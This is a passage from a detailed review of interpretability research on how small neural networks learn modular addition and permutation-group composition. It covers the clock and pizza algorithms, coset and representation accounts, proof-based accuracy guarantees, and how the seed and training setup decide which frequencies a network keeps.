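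With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the pizza algorithm, which is weak on certain pairs. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% accuracy and Model B reached 100%.

The 91.4% is uncertain because a footnote in the same paper gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles. The two figures may come from different deletions, since an appendix gives 99.7% as the accuracy after removing the accompanying circles, which would leave the rest of the embedding in place. On either figure, the three main circles account for most of Model A's accuracy.

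Zhong and colleagues then compared all 205,379 logits (59 × 59 × 59) with the two formulas, again with one circle at a time.

| Frequency of the circle kept in Model A | Variation the pizza formula accounts for | Variation the clock formula accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

Both formulas contain the same wave, cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock formula would account for about 80% of the variation even in a network that used the pizza algorithm perfectly. The 75% therefore does not mean that three-quarters of Model A's computation follows the clock algorithm.

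This overlap also makes some of the fits that Nanda and colleagues reported ambiguous. The 95% for their main network is too high for a pure pizza algorithm, but the scores in the mid-80s for some of the others could come from a noisy version of the clock algorithm or from something closer to the pizza algorithm.

There is less evidence that Model B uses the clock algorithm than that Model A uses the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues do not report comparing Model B's logits with the clock formula. They classify it as a clock because of its two scores, its behavior with isolated circles and its similarity to the network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how networks train on modular addition, also found the pizza algorithm, which provides some independent confirmation of it.

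### Attention rate and width

To find out when a network learns which algorithm, Zhong and colleagues built a series of networks between Model A and Model B. They introduced a setting called the attention rate, r, which mixes the two kinds of copying weights:

weights used = r × learned weights + (1 − r) × constant weights

The network is Model A when the attention rate r is 0 and Model B when r is 1. One set of runs used one-layer transformers of width 128, with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. A second set also drew the width at random, between 32 and 512. A third used transformers with two to four layers, a width of 128 and random attention rates.

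Most of the networks with circular embeddings had either low gradient symmetricity, which Zhong and colleagues read as the clock, or low distance irrelevance, which they read as the pizza. At width 128, networks learned the pizza at low attention rates and the clock at high ones, with a clear transition between them. When the width varied too, the boundary was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues fitted the boundary statistically, once with a cutoff of 98% for gradient symmetricity and once with a cutoff of 0.6 for distance irrelevance.

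"The Clock and the Pizza" attributes the boundary between the two algorithms to the balance between attention and the linear layers, which compute weighted sums. At a high attention rate, the network can use attention to multiply, which favors the clock. At a low rate, it has to rely on the linear layers and ReLUs, which suit the pizza. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable, but attention still supplies only one number for each vector it copies, so the balance shifts toward the pizza.

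This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. In these transformers, doubling the width also doubles the number of hidden units and the size of each attention head, while the learning rate and weight decay stay the same. Any of these changes could move the boundary.

If wider networks favor the pizza, as the boundary suggests, a sufficiently wide one should learn it even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training transformers of width 1,024 with an attention rate of 1. After several tries, they obtained one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, so it is a pizza by both measurements. A network can therefore learn the pizza without constant attention, although constant attention makes it more likely.

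Zhong and colleagues still found pizzas, clocks and the transition between them when they replaced the ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, and when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings. The results also held when they added an equals sign after the inputs, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformers.

### What the seed changes

Zhong and colleagues write in their abstract that small changes to hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) and initializations can lead to different algorithms. Their experiments give much better evidence about the settings than about the initial weights. Each run in the main experiments had a new attention rate as well as a new seed, and runs in the second set also had a new width, so any two networks that learned different algorithms also had different settings. If runs with almost the same attention rate and width often learned different algorithms,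 that would be evidence that the seed matters, but the paper doesn't report how many such runs there were.

The width-1,024 transformers are more informative, because their setup was fixed. It took several tries to get a circular pizza, which implies that the others produced something else. Zhong and colleagues do not report whether those networks were clocks or had no circles at all.

An appendix describes several perceptron designs, each of which they trained repeatedly with fixed settings:

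| What the network does with the two embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds them, then one hidden layer | Less pizza-like than the two designs below |
| Adds them, then two hidden layers | Lower distance irrelevance, more often circular |
| Passes each through a layer, adds the results, then another hidden layer | Very similar to adding with two hidden layers |
| Joins them end to end, then one hidden layer | Very high distance irrelevance, more often non-circular |

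Architecture matters. The design that joins the embeddings, which Chughtai and colleagues also used, gave very different results from the design that adds them, although both have one hidden layer. Giving the two inputs separate embeddings in the adding design made little difference, so the contrast comes from adding versus joining. The seed matters too. Joining the embeddings made non-circular networks more likely, but Zhong and colleagues also show a circular network trained with the same setup.

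Later measurements found a wide spread among transformers too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed both scores with fixed settings for each architecture. Scores for networks with ordinary attention varied widely and overlapped with those for constant-attention networks. Because the settings were fixed, this variation must come from the seed. It indicates a difference in mechanism only if the scores do separate two mechanisms.

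Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks between the two extremes may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas, because the scores change continuously across the boundary. They do not examine the individual circles in such a network. McCracken and colleagues later credited them with showing that clock and pizza circuits can coexist in one network, but the paper only documents in detail several pizzas side by side in Model A.

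"The Clock and the Pizza" describes one transformer with ordinary attention whose logits showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. If that pattern came from the pizza algorithm, the network moved toward the clock algorithm within a single run, so a network's classification can also depend on when training stops.

### The networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues' main plots of the results on the boundary include only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority of those trained. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs, 34.31% had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The pattern is noisier in an appendix that includes the other networks.

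Zhong and colleagues sorted the networks by circularity, the share of a principal component that a single wave can account for, averaged over the first four components of the embedding. Four pure waves would score 100%. A network counted as circular if it scored at least 99.5%, and Models A and B both scored around 99.8%. Because the cutoff is strict, the excluded networks may include both nearly circular ones and ones that look nothing like a circle.

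The embeddings of some excluded networks resembled a straight line, and those of others formed a three-dimensional curve like a Lissajous figure, the looping pattern made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Such networks were more common among the deeper transformers and also appeared at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future study, so their finding that clocks and pizzas dominate applies only to networks with circular embeddings.

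McCracken and colleagues claim to have answered the open questions about these embeddings. They examined a network trained on addition modulo 91, whose hidden units fell into clusters with main frequencies of 35, 25, 8 and 42. They saw a circle when they plotted two principal components with the same frequency against each other, and a Lissajous curve when the frequencies differed, for example 35 against 8. On this account, the strange shapes come from pairing components that belong to different circles.

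That explains how a network built from circles can produce such a picture, but it probably doesn't explain why so many networks failed the circularity test. The test scores each component separately, so a pure wave gets the maximum score no matter what it is plotted against. If the components in McCracken and colleagues' example are close to pure waves, their network would pass. The excluded networks failed because at least some of their components were not pure waves.

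One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues define a non-circular embedding as one that does not form a circle in any plane, but check only the first four principal components. If two circles contribute almost equally to the variation in the embedding, the principal components can be mixtures of both. A component that is half one frequency and half another scores only 50%, even though the circles exist in other planes. In about a quarter of their runs, McCracken and colleagues found another source of mixed frequencies in small groups of hidden units that respond to several related frequencies at once. Neither study reports searching the excluded embeddings for circles in other planes, so it is unclear how many of these networks use a clock or pizza algorithm that the test missed and how many do something else.

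## 2023 to 2024: other groups, and two accounts of the same networks

Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms by comparing two networks. In research on other groups, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task, combining reorderings of five objects, but disagreed about how it worked. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it sorts the reorderings into sets and rules out those that cannot contain the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure in the weights that connects the two accounts.

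### Representations and cosets

S₃ is the group of reorderings of three objects, and S₅ is the group of reorderings of five. The six elements of S₃ are also the symmetries of an equilateral triangle with one object at each corner. The triangle can stay as it is, turn by a third of a full turn in either direction, or flip over an axis through any of its three corners. Each of these six moves rearranges the objects differently.

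Every symmetry has a 2 × 2 matrix, a square of four numbers that determines where each point of the plane goes. With the triangle's center at the origin and one corner at the top, two of the flips have these matrices:

- the flip that keeps the top corner in place: first row (−1, 0), second row (0, 1)
- the flip that keeps the lower left corner in place: first row (0.5, 0.866), second row (0.866, −0.5)

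Multiplying the top corner's matrix by the lower left corner's gives the rows (−0.5, −0.866) and (0.866, −0.5), which is the matrix for a third of a turn counterclockwise. Flipping the triangle over the lower left corner's axis and then over the top corner's produces the same turn. A representation of a group is a set of matrices matched to the group's elements in this way, so that multiplying two matrices always corresponds to combining two elements.

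S₃ also has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which shuffle a list of three numbers. Shuffling does not change a list of three equal numbers, so with a suitable choice of axes, each matrix splits into two independent blocks, a single 1 and the triangle's 2 × 2 matrix. The triangle's representation is irreducible, meaning that its 2 × 2 matrices do not split any further, because no line through the center stays in place under all six symmetries.

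The other two irreducible representations of S₃ use single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element, so it carries no information. The sign representation assigns 1 to reorderings made up of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

S₅ has seven irreducible representations: the trivial one, the sign, two of dimension 4, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. The standard representation, which has dimension 4, is the counterpart of the triangle and permutes five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Multiplying it by the sign gives the other 4-dimensional representation.

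For modular addition, the irreducible representations are essentially the circles described in the earlier sections. Frequency k corresponds to matrices that rotate the plane by multiples of k/p of a turn. The question of which representations a network learns therefore generalizes the question of which frequencies it uses.

Cosets divide a group into equal parts. The two arrangements with A in first place, ABC and ACB, form a subgroup of S₃, because combining them never produces a third arrangement. Multiplying both by one fixed element gives a coset. Multiplying on one side gives the cosets with A in second place (BAC and CAB) and A in third place (BCA and CBA). Multiplying on the other side gives the cosets with B in first place (BAC and BCA) and C in first place (CAB and CBA). Each coset of this subgroup therefore consists of the arrangements that have a certain object in a certain place.

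### Group composition via representations

Chughtai and colleagues call their proposed algorithm group composition via representations. For one irreducible representation, which they write as ρ, it has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).

2. The hidden layer multiplies the two matrices. Because ρ is a representation, the product is the matrix of the answer:

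   ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

3. The final weights contain the matrix ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate c, where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The logit of c is the trace of the full product (the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal):

   tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

If c is the correct answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity element. Its matrix has only ones on the diagonal, and no matrix in the representation has a larger trace.

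In the triangle example, the two flips combine to a third of a turn. The candidate for that turn gets a logit of 2, all three flips get 0, and the other two candidates get −1. A network can also use several representations and add up their logits. If it adds the sign representation here, the correct candidate gets 3 and the next highest gets 0, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 3.

For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, with w = 2πk/p, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). This is twice the clock's logit, so the clock is a special case.

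The evidence from the main S₅ network, a perceptron, fits the first and last steps well. The standard and sign representations together accounted for nearly all the variation in its input weights and 84.8% of the variation in its logits. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the logits, the test loss fell by 70%. Each hidden unit that activated was devoted to one representation, 119 to the standard and seven to the sign, and the other two never activated.

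Step 2 is less certain. For the sign representation, the researchers could read the multiplication directly from the weights. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then

|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

and four ReLUs are enough to compute the left-hand side. But a product of two 4 × 4 matrices has 16 entries, each a sum of four products. Chughtai and colleagues expected the network to compute these in a similar way but did not work out how.

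The matrices ρ(ab) could be recovered almost exactly from the hidden layer, but they accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard units, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) on their own accounted for 76.7%. Deleting that 11.3% made the network worse than guessing, so the network clearly depends on it, but the test does not show that the network produced it by multiplying matrices.

### Which representations each network learned

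To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained perceptrons and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, which makes 56 networks. The groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the reorderings of five and of six objects, and the even reorderings of five objects. The representations that contributed to the logits of the S₅ networks were:

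| Seed | Perceptron | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard × sign, standard, one 5-dimensional | sign, standard × sign |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard × sign |
| 3 | sign, standard, the other 5-dimensional | sign, standard |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |

The amount of variation depended on the group and the architecture. All four transformers trained on the reorderings of six objects used the same 5-dimensional representation, and three also used the sign representation. For addition modulo 113, every network used a different set of frequencies. The perceptrons used 10 to 15 frequencies, and the transformers used three or four.

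Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 perceptrons on S₅ with different seeds. The networks learned the sign and the standard representation most often. The other 4-dimensional representation and the two 5-dimensional ones appeared less often, at similar rates, and no network learned the 6-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more.

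The researchers had expected networks to prefer simple representations, meaning those of low dimension. The counts fit this only loosely. Networks often learned 5-dimensional representations, although 4-dimensional ones are sufficient. They also favored the standard representation over its product with the sign representation, although both have dimension 4 and the product performs better for a given size of weights. Small networks sometimes dropped the sign representation late in training, which made room for a larger one.

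Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. In their view, the shared family has one possible circuit for each irreducible representation. They concluded that analyzing one network is not enough. Their main network contained only two of the six useful representations, so they could not have found the others by studying it alone.

The networks differ in measurable ways, which is straightforward evidence against strong universality. Outside modular addition, however, the evidence for a shared family is weaker. The trace formula accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in the logits for the cyclic groups, but 25% to 85% for the other five groups. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the gap to by-products of multiplying with ReLUs, but a gap of that size is also consistent with a different account of the hidden layer.

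### A circuit that tests for cosets

Stander and colleagues copied the perceptron design and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of reorderings of six objects. Looking at the hidden units' inputs before the ReLU, they noticed that one unit's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the six cosets of a 20-element subgroup of S₅.

They then checked every unit against every subgroup, 156 for S₅ and 1,455 for S₆. For each pair, they calculated how much the unit's input still varied within the cosets, relative to its overall variation. Over 99.2% of the units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, and for most of them, almost no variation remained. From this pattern, Stander and colleagues worked out the following circuit, here for the question of whether the combined reordering moves the object in fifth place to first place:

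1. The reordering that comes first sends the object in fifth place to some intermediate place. The hidden unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether that is place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

2. The reordering that comes second fills first place from some place. The unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, again for places 1 to 5.

3. The unit adds the two numbers. The sum is 0 exactly when both places are the same, which means that the object travels from fifth place to first.

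4. The ReLU passes on positive sums and blocks negative ones. Another unit with all signs reversed covers the negative sums, so both units stay inactive only if the object arrives in first place.

5. If either unit is active, the final weights lower the logits of the 24 candidates that move the fifth object to first place, relative to the other candidates.

These 24 candidates form a coset. S₅ has 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final places. Together, the answers identify each of the 120 reorderings, and only the correct candidate receives no deductions. The networks also used other subgroups. Every network had at least two units for the sign, which distinguishes even reorderings from odd ones.

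The results of deleting units supported this account. In 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, removing all the units that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged, and in the other two it fell to 99% and 98%. In the median network, the researchers could remove the 42 worst-fitting of its 128 units without losing any accuracy.

### What the causal tests could show

Stander and colleagues argued that fitting a pattern is not enough, so they also changed the networks to test predictions based on the coset circuit. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs should ruin the network's performance, because each contains a different kind of coset. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden units should do no harm, because only the difference between zero and nonzero matters, but reversing one should prevent the sums from canceling. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because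 a single unit could then detect both positive and negative sums. Random noise that raises the sums should do more damage than noise that lowers them.

All of these predictions held. But Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the whole group and 0 alone, so these networks cannot use the coset circuit.

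| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both groups. The tests could have refuted the coset account but gave it little support, because networks that work differently also pass them.

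### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues agreed with Chughtai and colleagues that each network concentrates on a few irreducible representations, but disagreed about what happens between the embeddings and the logits. They found no evidence that the weights store the representtations' matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except in the case of the one-dimensional sign representation.

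They argued that the coset circuit would produce the same evidence. A candidate that shares many cosets with the correct answer avoids many deductions, so its logit is high, and the number of shared cosets is closely related to the trace. In S₃, the correct candidate matches the answer in all three places, a candidate that differs by one swap matches it in one, and the remaining two candidates match it in none. These counts of 3, 1 and 0 are each one more than the traces of 2, 0 and −1. A good fit between the trace and the logits therefore cannot show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets.

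Stander and colleagues also pointed to observations that matrix multiplication does not predict:

- The inputs to nearly all hidden units are almost constant on cosets.
- Units for the same coset have similar final weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For units that share only a family of related subgroups, and often the same representation, the average is −0.2%.
- Circuits for one ten-element subgroup used one 5-dimensional representation in some runs and the other in different runs, although the circuits behaved identically.
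- Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss from about 0.000002 to practically zero.

The last point is weak, because Wu and colleagues saw the loss fall from 0.071 to 0.0045 when they replaced ReLU(x) with |x| in their networks for addition modulo 53, where the coset account does not apply. They explain the drop by writing ReLU(x) as half of x plus half of |x|. The halves of x cancel across the units, so the switch roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always right. The first two observations are harder to explain with the earlier account, because it doesn't specify which combinations of matrix entries each unit uses.

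### The structure that connects the two accounts

Wu and colleagues looked at those combinations and found that the weights contain small sets of vectors that the group's matrices move onto one another. They call such a set a ρ-set. For S₃, the simplest ρ-set is the three corners of the triangle. For the standard representation of S₅, it is the five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In a network trained on the reorderings of four objects, the vectors formed a tetrahedron.

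A complete circuit has one hidden unit, or several acting together, for every ordered pair of vectors in the set. All units in the circuit also share one further vector. For the standard representation of S₅, this shared vector can be written as five fixed numbers, h₁ to h₅, one for each place. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in Stander and colleagues' example are one possible choice.

From a proof by Wu and colleagues, one can derive a simple rule for the logits. Take a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is what remains of the candidate c after undoing both inputs. This remainder changes nothing if c is correct and moves at least two objects if it is not. For every object that it moves from place i to place j, the logit falls by

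ReLU(hᵢ − hⱼ)

If the five numbers are all different, a wrong candidate always moves some object to a place with a lower number, so only the correct candidate loses nothing.

The same rule for S₃, with h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = −1, gives scores that resemble those of the two earlier accounts but are not identical to them:

| What remains of the candidate | Trace | Shared places | Score from the ρ-set |
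|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct candidate) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap of places 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap of places 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap of places 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Either turn of the triangle | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The trace gives the same value for all three swaps, but the ρ-set circuit does not. This could partly explain why the trace formula accounted for so little of the logits in many of Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

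The ρ-set also explains both teams' findings. Each vector in the set stays in place under some subgroup, so a unit built from it is constant on that subgroup's cosets. Because the vectors move according to one irreducible representation, the unit uses only that representation. Wu and colleagues proved that the inputs to a unit come from a ρ-set exactly when they have both properties. Neither property is enough by itself. The trace uses only one representation but isn't constant on cosets, while a yes-or-no test for membership in a coset always includes the trivial representation, which the trained units lack.

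The earlier accounts did not describe how the units work together. Many choices of input numbers cancel when required, and the coset account does not determine which of them a network uses or whether different units use matching ones. Since a complete circuit contains every pair and uses the same common vector throughout, its logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The correct answer therefore leads by the same amount for every pair of inputs.

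### Why some representations are more common

The size of the ρ-sets may explain the uneven counts in the 50-seed experiment. A complete circuit needs one unit for each ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set, except for the sign representation, which needs only two.

| Representation of S₅ | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Units in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2 |
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 |
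| One of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard × sign (dimension 4) | 10 | 100 |
| The other of dimension 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that this order matches the order of the counts. The match is convincing at the extremes, because the order explains why the standard representation appears more often than its product with the sign and why the 6-dimensional representation is absent. The match in the middle means less, because Chughtai and colleagues described those three counts as roughly equal.

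The networks in the 50-seed experiment had 128 hidden units, fewer than the 144 needed for a complete circuit, yet each 5-dimensional representation appeared in some of them. If Wu and colleagues are right about the circuits, at least some of these networks must have used an incomplete version or a different method. The uneven counts also matter for any argument that assumes all possible solutions are equally likely.

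### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Because causal tests had proved so permissive, Wu and colleagues instead used a method from earlier work by Gross and colleagues. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The simplest such program runs the network on all 14,400 pairs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a guarantee with less computation.

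For the ρ-set account, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, using the vectors found in the real one.
2. It calculates the lead of the correct answer in the idealized network. Because the lead is the same for all pairs, a single pair is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network can deviate from the idealized one.
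4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the program compares the idealized network with the real weights. If they differ too much, the guaranteed accuracy drops, possibly to zero.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. All were almost perfectly accurate, so a low guarantee reflected a gap in the explanation or the proof rather than a failure of the network. The ρ-set program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair of inputs.

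The coset account did much worse, with a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. Where that account does not specify the weights, the program has to assume the worst case, and the possible deviation was then always larger than the lead. Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because they may have made some of these assumptions more pessimistic than necessary. They did not build a program from the matrix account of Chughtai and colleagues, which does not specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

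### The networks that the proof did not cover

When Wu and colleagues examined the weights, they found that 45 of the 100 networks deviated from the ρ-set circuit in one of two ways. (The remaining ten fit the description but got weaker guarantees.)

In some networks, the vector that should be the same for all units in a circuit varied from unit to unit. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, so the researchers suspected that training had got stuck at a worse solution. Even in these networks, the vectors all lay in a single plane.

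In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no hidden unit. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs from a sample of its terms, much as one can estimate the area under a curve from a limited number of points. Yip and colleagues had described a similar approximation in networks trained on modular addition. Missing pairs were more common for groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. For the even reorderings of five objects, 78 of 100 networks deviated in one of the two ways, even though the researchers had doubled the number of hidden units to try to prevent this.

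All 100 S₅ networks had the same training set, so differences between them come from the seed. The mechanism was found in only about half of them, but every network that Wu and colleagues examined still had both of the earlier properties: its units use a single representation and are constant on cosets. The exceptions therefore look more like damaged or incomplete versions of the same circuit than like an unrelated procedure, though this remains a guess until someone works out how they reach the right answers.

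### Rival explanations and rival algorithms

Chughtai and colleagues disagree with Stander and colleagues about how the same kind of network works. Both teams' descriptions of the individual units hold for the same weights. Their explanations may both be partly right, or one may be wrong, but in either case the disagreement is not evidence about whether trained networks learn different algorithms for the same task.

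To establish that networks learn different algorithms, researchers need a measurement that differs between the networks. Zhong and colleagues had one for modular addition. When only one circle was left in the embedding, Model A's accuracy depended on the difference between the inputs, while Model B's did not. This contrast exists however the models are described, although it is debatable whether it is large enough to count as a difference in algorithm.

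The clearest measured differences between networks trained on S₅ are in the representations they use. These are differences in features, like the different frequencies in modular addition. The deviations that Wu and colleagues found are the best candidates for a difference in mechanism, but nobody has a tested explanation of the networks that show them.

The episode also complicates claims that all networks use one algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues reported that all their networks used matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues reported that practically all of theirs used cosets. Both teams checked many networks, but mainly for properties that several algorithms share. Repeating such a check with more seeds shows that the property is common, but doesn't make the proposed algorithm more likely to be correct.

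### Later work on groups

Since 2024, researchers have tried to connect these results with modular addition and to derive them from theory. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, which would link them to the coset circuits in networks trained on reorderings. They first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus is composite, but found that a network often had only one frequency that corresponded to exact cosets.

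Theoretical work has concentrated on why irreducible representations appear at all. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer of squaring units and finds that it learns the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each is present in the numbers that encode the group's elements. This finding applies to a fixed encoding chosen by the experimenter. In the S₅ experiments, the elements are arbitrary symbols and the network learns its own embedding, so the result does not directly predict which representations those networks keep.

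*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) takes up the same question for arbitrary finite groups, including those in which the order of the inputs matters. Why a network learns some representations rather than others is still unexplained. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, notes that the learned representations vary with the seed and that researchers still discover them only after training. It says that a future theorem would have to explain the lists of learned representations that Chughtai and colleagues published.

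## 2023 to 2026: what the seed decides and what the training setup decides

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that networks with squaring units use every available frequency when their margin is as large as possible. The theorem predicts, before training, which features these networks learn. Trained transformers keep only a few frequencies, and which ones they keep depends on the seed. Later studies have traced part of this difference to the training setup and have begun to explain how the initial weights determine which frequencies remain.

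### The network with the largest margin

The margin on one pair of inputs is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The network's margin is the smallest of these values, taken from the pair where the network comes closest to a mistake. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin without changing the network's procedure, so Morwani and colleagues compare networks whose weights have the same overall size.

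There is some reason to expect training to favor a large margin. Wei and colleagues had proved that, as the penalty on large weights becomes vanishingly small, the network that minimizes loss and penalty together approaches the maximum margin. Morwani and colleagues' theorem describes this maximum under the following conditions:

- The modulus p is a prime larger than 2.
- The network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p−1) units (232 for p = 59), and each unit squares its input.
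- The inputs are one-hot, meaning that each number enters as a list of p digits with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. There is no embedding, so every hidden unit has its own weight for every number.
- The size of the weights is their L₂,₃ norm: take the length of each hidden unit's list of weights, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root.
- The margin covers all p² pairs, with none held out.

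The largest possible margin is then √(2/27) / (√p · (p−1)). In every network that reaches it, each hidden unit's weights are cosines of a single frequency that satisfy Gromov's phase condition, and every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 appears in at least one unit.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Replace the highest wrong logit with the average wrong logit. This gives an easier margin, which is never smaller than the real one. Averages add up across hidden units, so it is possible to look for the best units one at a time.

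2. Averaged over all pairs, a unit's contribution to the easier margin is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term multiplies the strength of that frequency in the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights. A unit that divides its squared weight evenly between two frequencies gets about 0.35 of the full value from each, or 0.71 in total, so the best units use only one.

3. Combine such units into a network in which all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The average wrong logit then equals the highest, so the easier margin equals the real one and no network can do better.

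The wrong answers all tie only when every frequency is present. For p = 59, the 29 waves cos(2πkd/59) add up to 29 at the correct answer (d = 0) and to exactly −0.5 at every other distance d. If one wave is missing, some wrong answers score higher than others.

In such a network, the seed can still affect the phases and how many units share a frequency, but not which frequencies appear. The data alone does not force a network to use waves. Morwani and colleagues construct a network of squaring units that answers every pair correctly with weights that are not concentrated on a few frequencies. Its margin is smaller, so the preference for a large margin rules it out.

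The theorem describes the best possible network but does not establish whether training finds it. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, networks with squaring units and a penalty on the L₂,₃ norm approached the maximum. Nearly every unit had a single frequency, and all frequencies were present. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, about 90% of the power in each unit's input weights was at its main frequency.

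Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for some other groups, including the reorderings of five objects. For this last group, a network with the maximum margin uses every irreducible representation except the trivial one, but the theorem requires at least 1,190 hidden units. The 6-dimensional representation may therefore be missing from Chughtai and colleagues' much smaller ReLU networks because of their setup rather than because of the group.

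### From half the frequencies to a handful

Nanda and colleagues' transformers learned three to five frequencies, far below this maximum. They differ from the theorem's networks in several ways, including attention, ReLUs and a trainable embedding. McCracken and colleagues found that attention is not needed to explain the lower number. They trained perceptrons on moduli from 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about p/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number to a handful.

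McCracken and colleagues do not know why this happens, but they proved that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network adds up m waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with frequencies drawn at random. If

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm. For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead above 10% of the correct logit (δ = 0.1), four random frequencies are enough at p = 113 and six at p = 1,009. The counts in trained perceptrons and transformers also grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

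This explains how a network can solve the task with few frequencies, but not why training discards the others. A trainable embedding also doesn't always leave only a handful of frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues' perceptrons had one and still used at least ten.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, measured how other settings affect the number of frequencies that remain after training. Their networks had a trainable embedding and two hidden layers of 100 units. In the default setup, with modulus p = 59 and 128 numbers per embedding, three to five frequencies usually remained. The average rose with the modulus and the embedding size. Without weight decay, all the frequencies remained and the network did not generalize. Increasing the weight decay left fewer frequencies.

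### Which frequencies remain

A random embedding contains every frequency at roughly similar strength. Ding and colleagues call this strength the signal and calculate it from the size of each frequency's component in the embedding. During training, a few signals stay large while the others fall almost to zero. The researchers compare this to species competing for limited resources.

One experiment tested whether the starting embedding determines the outcome by training 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings. Every run had new hidden-layer weights and a new split between training and test pairs. The initial signal of a frequency had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which that frequency remained.

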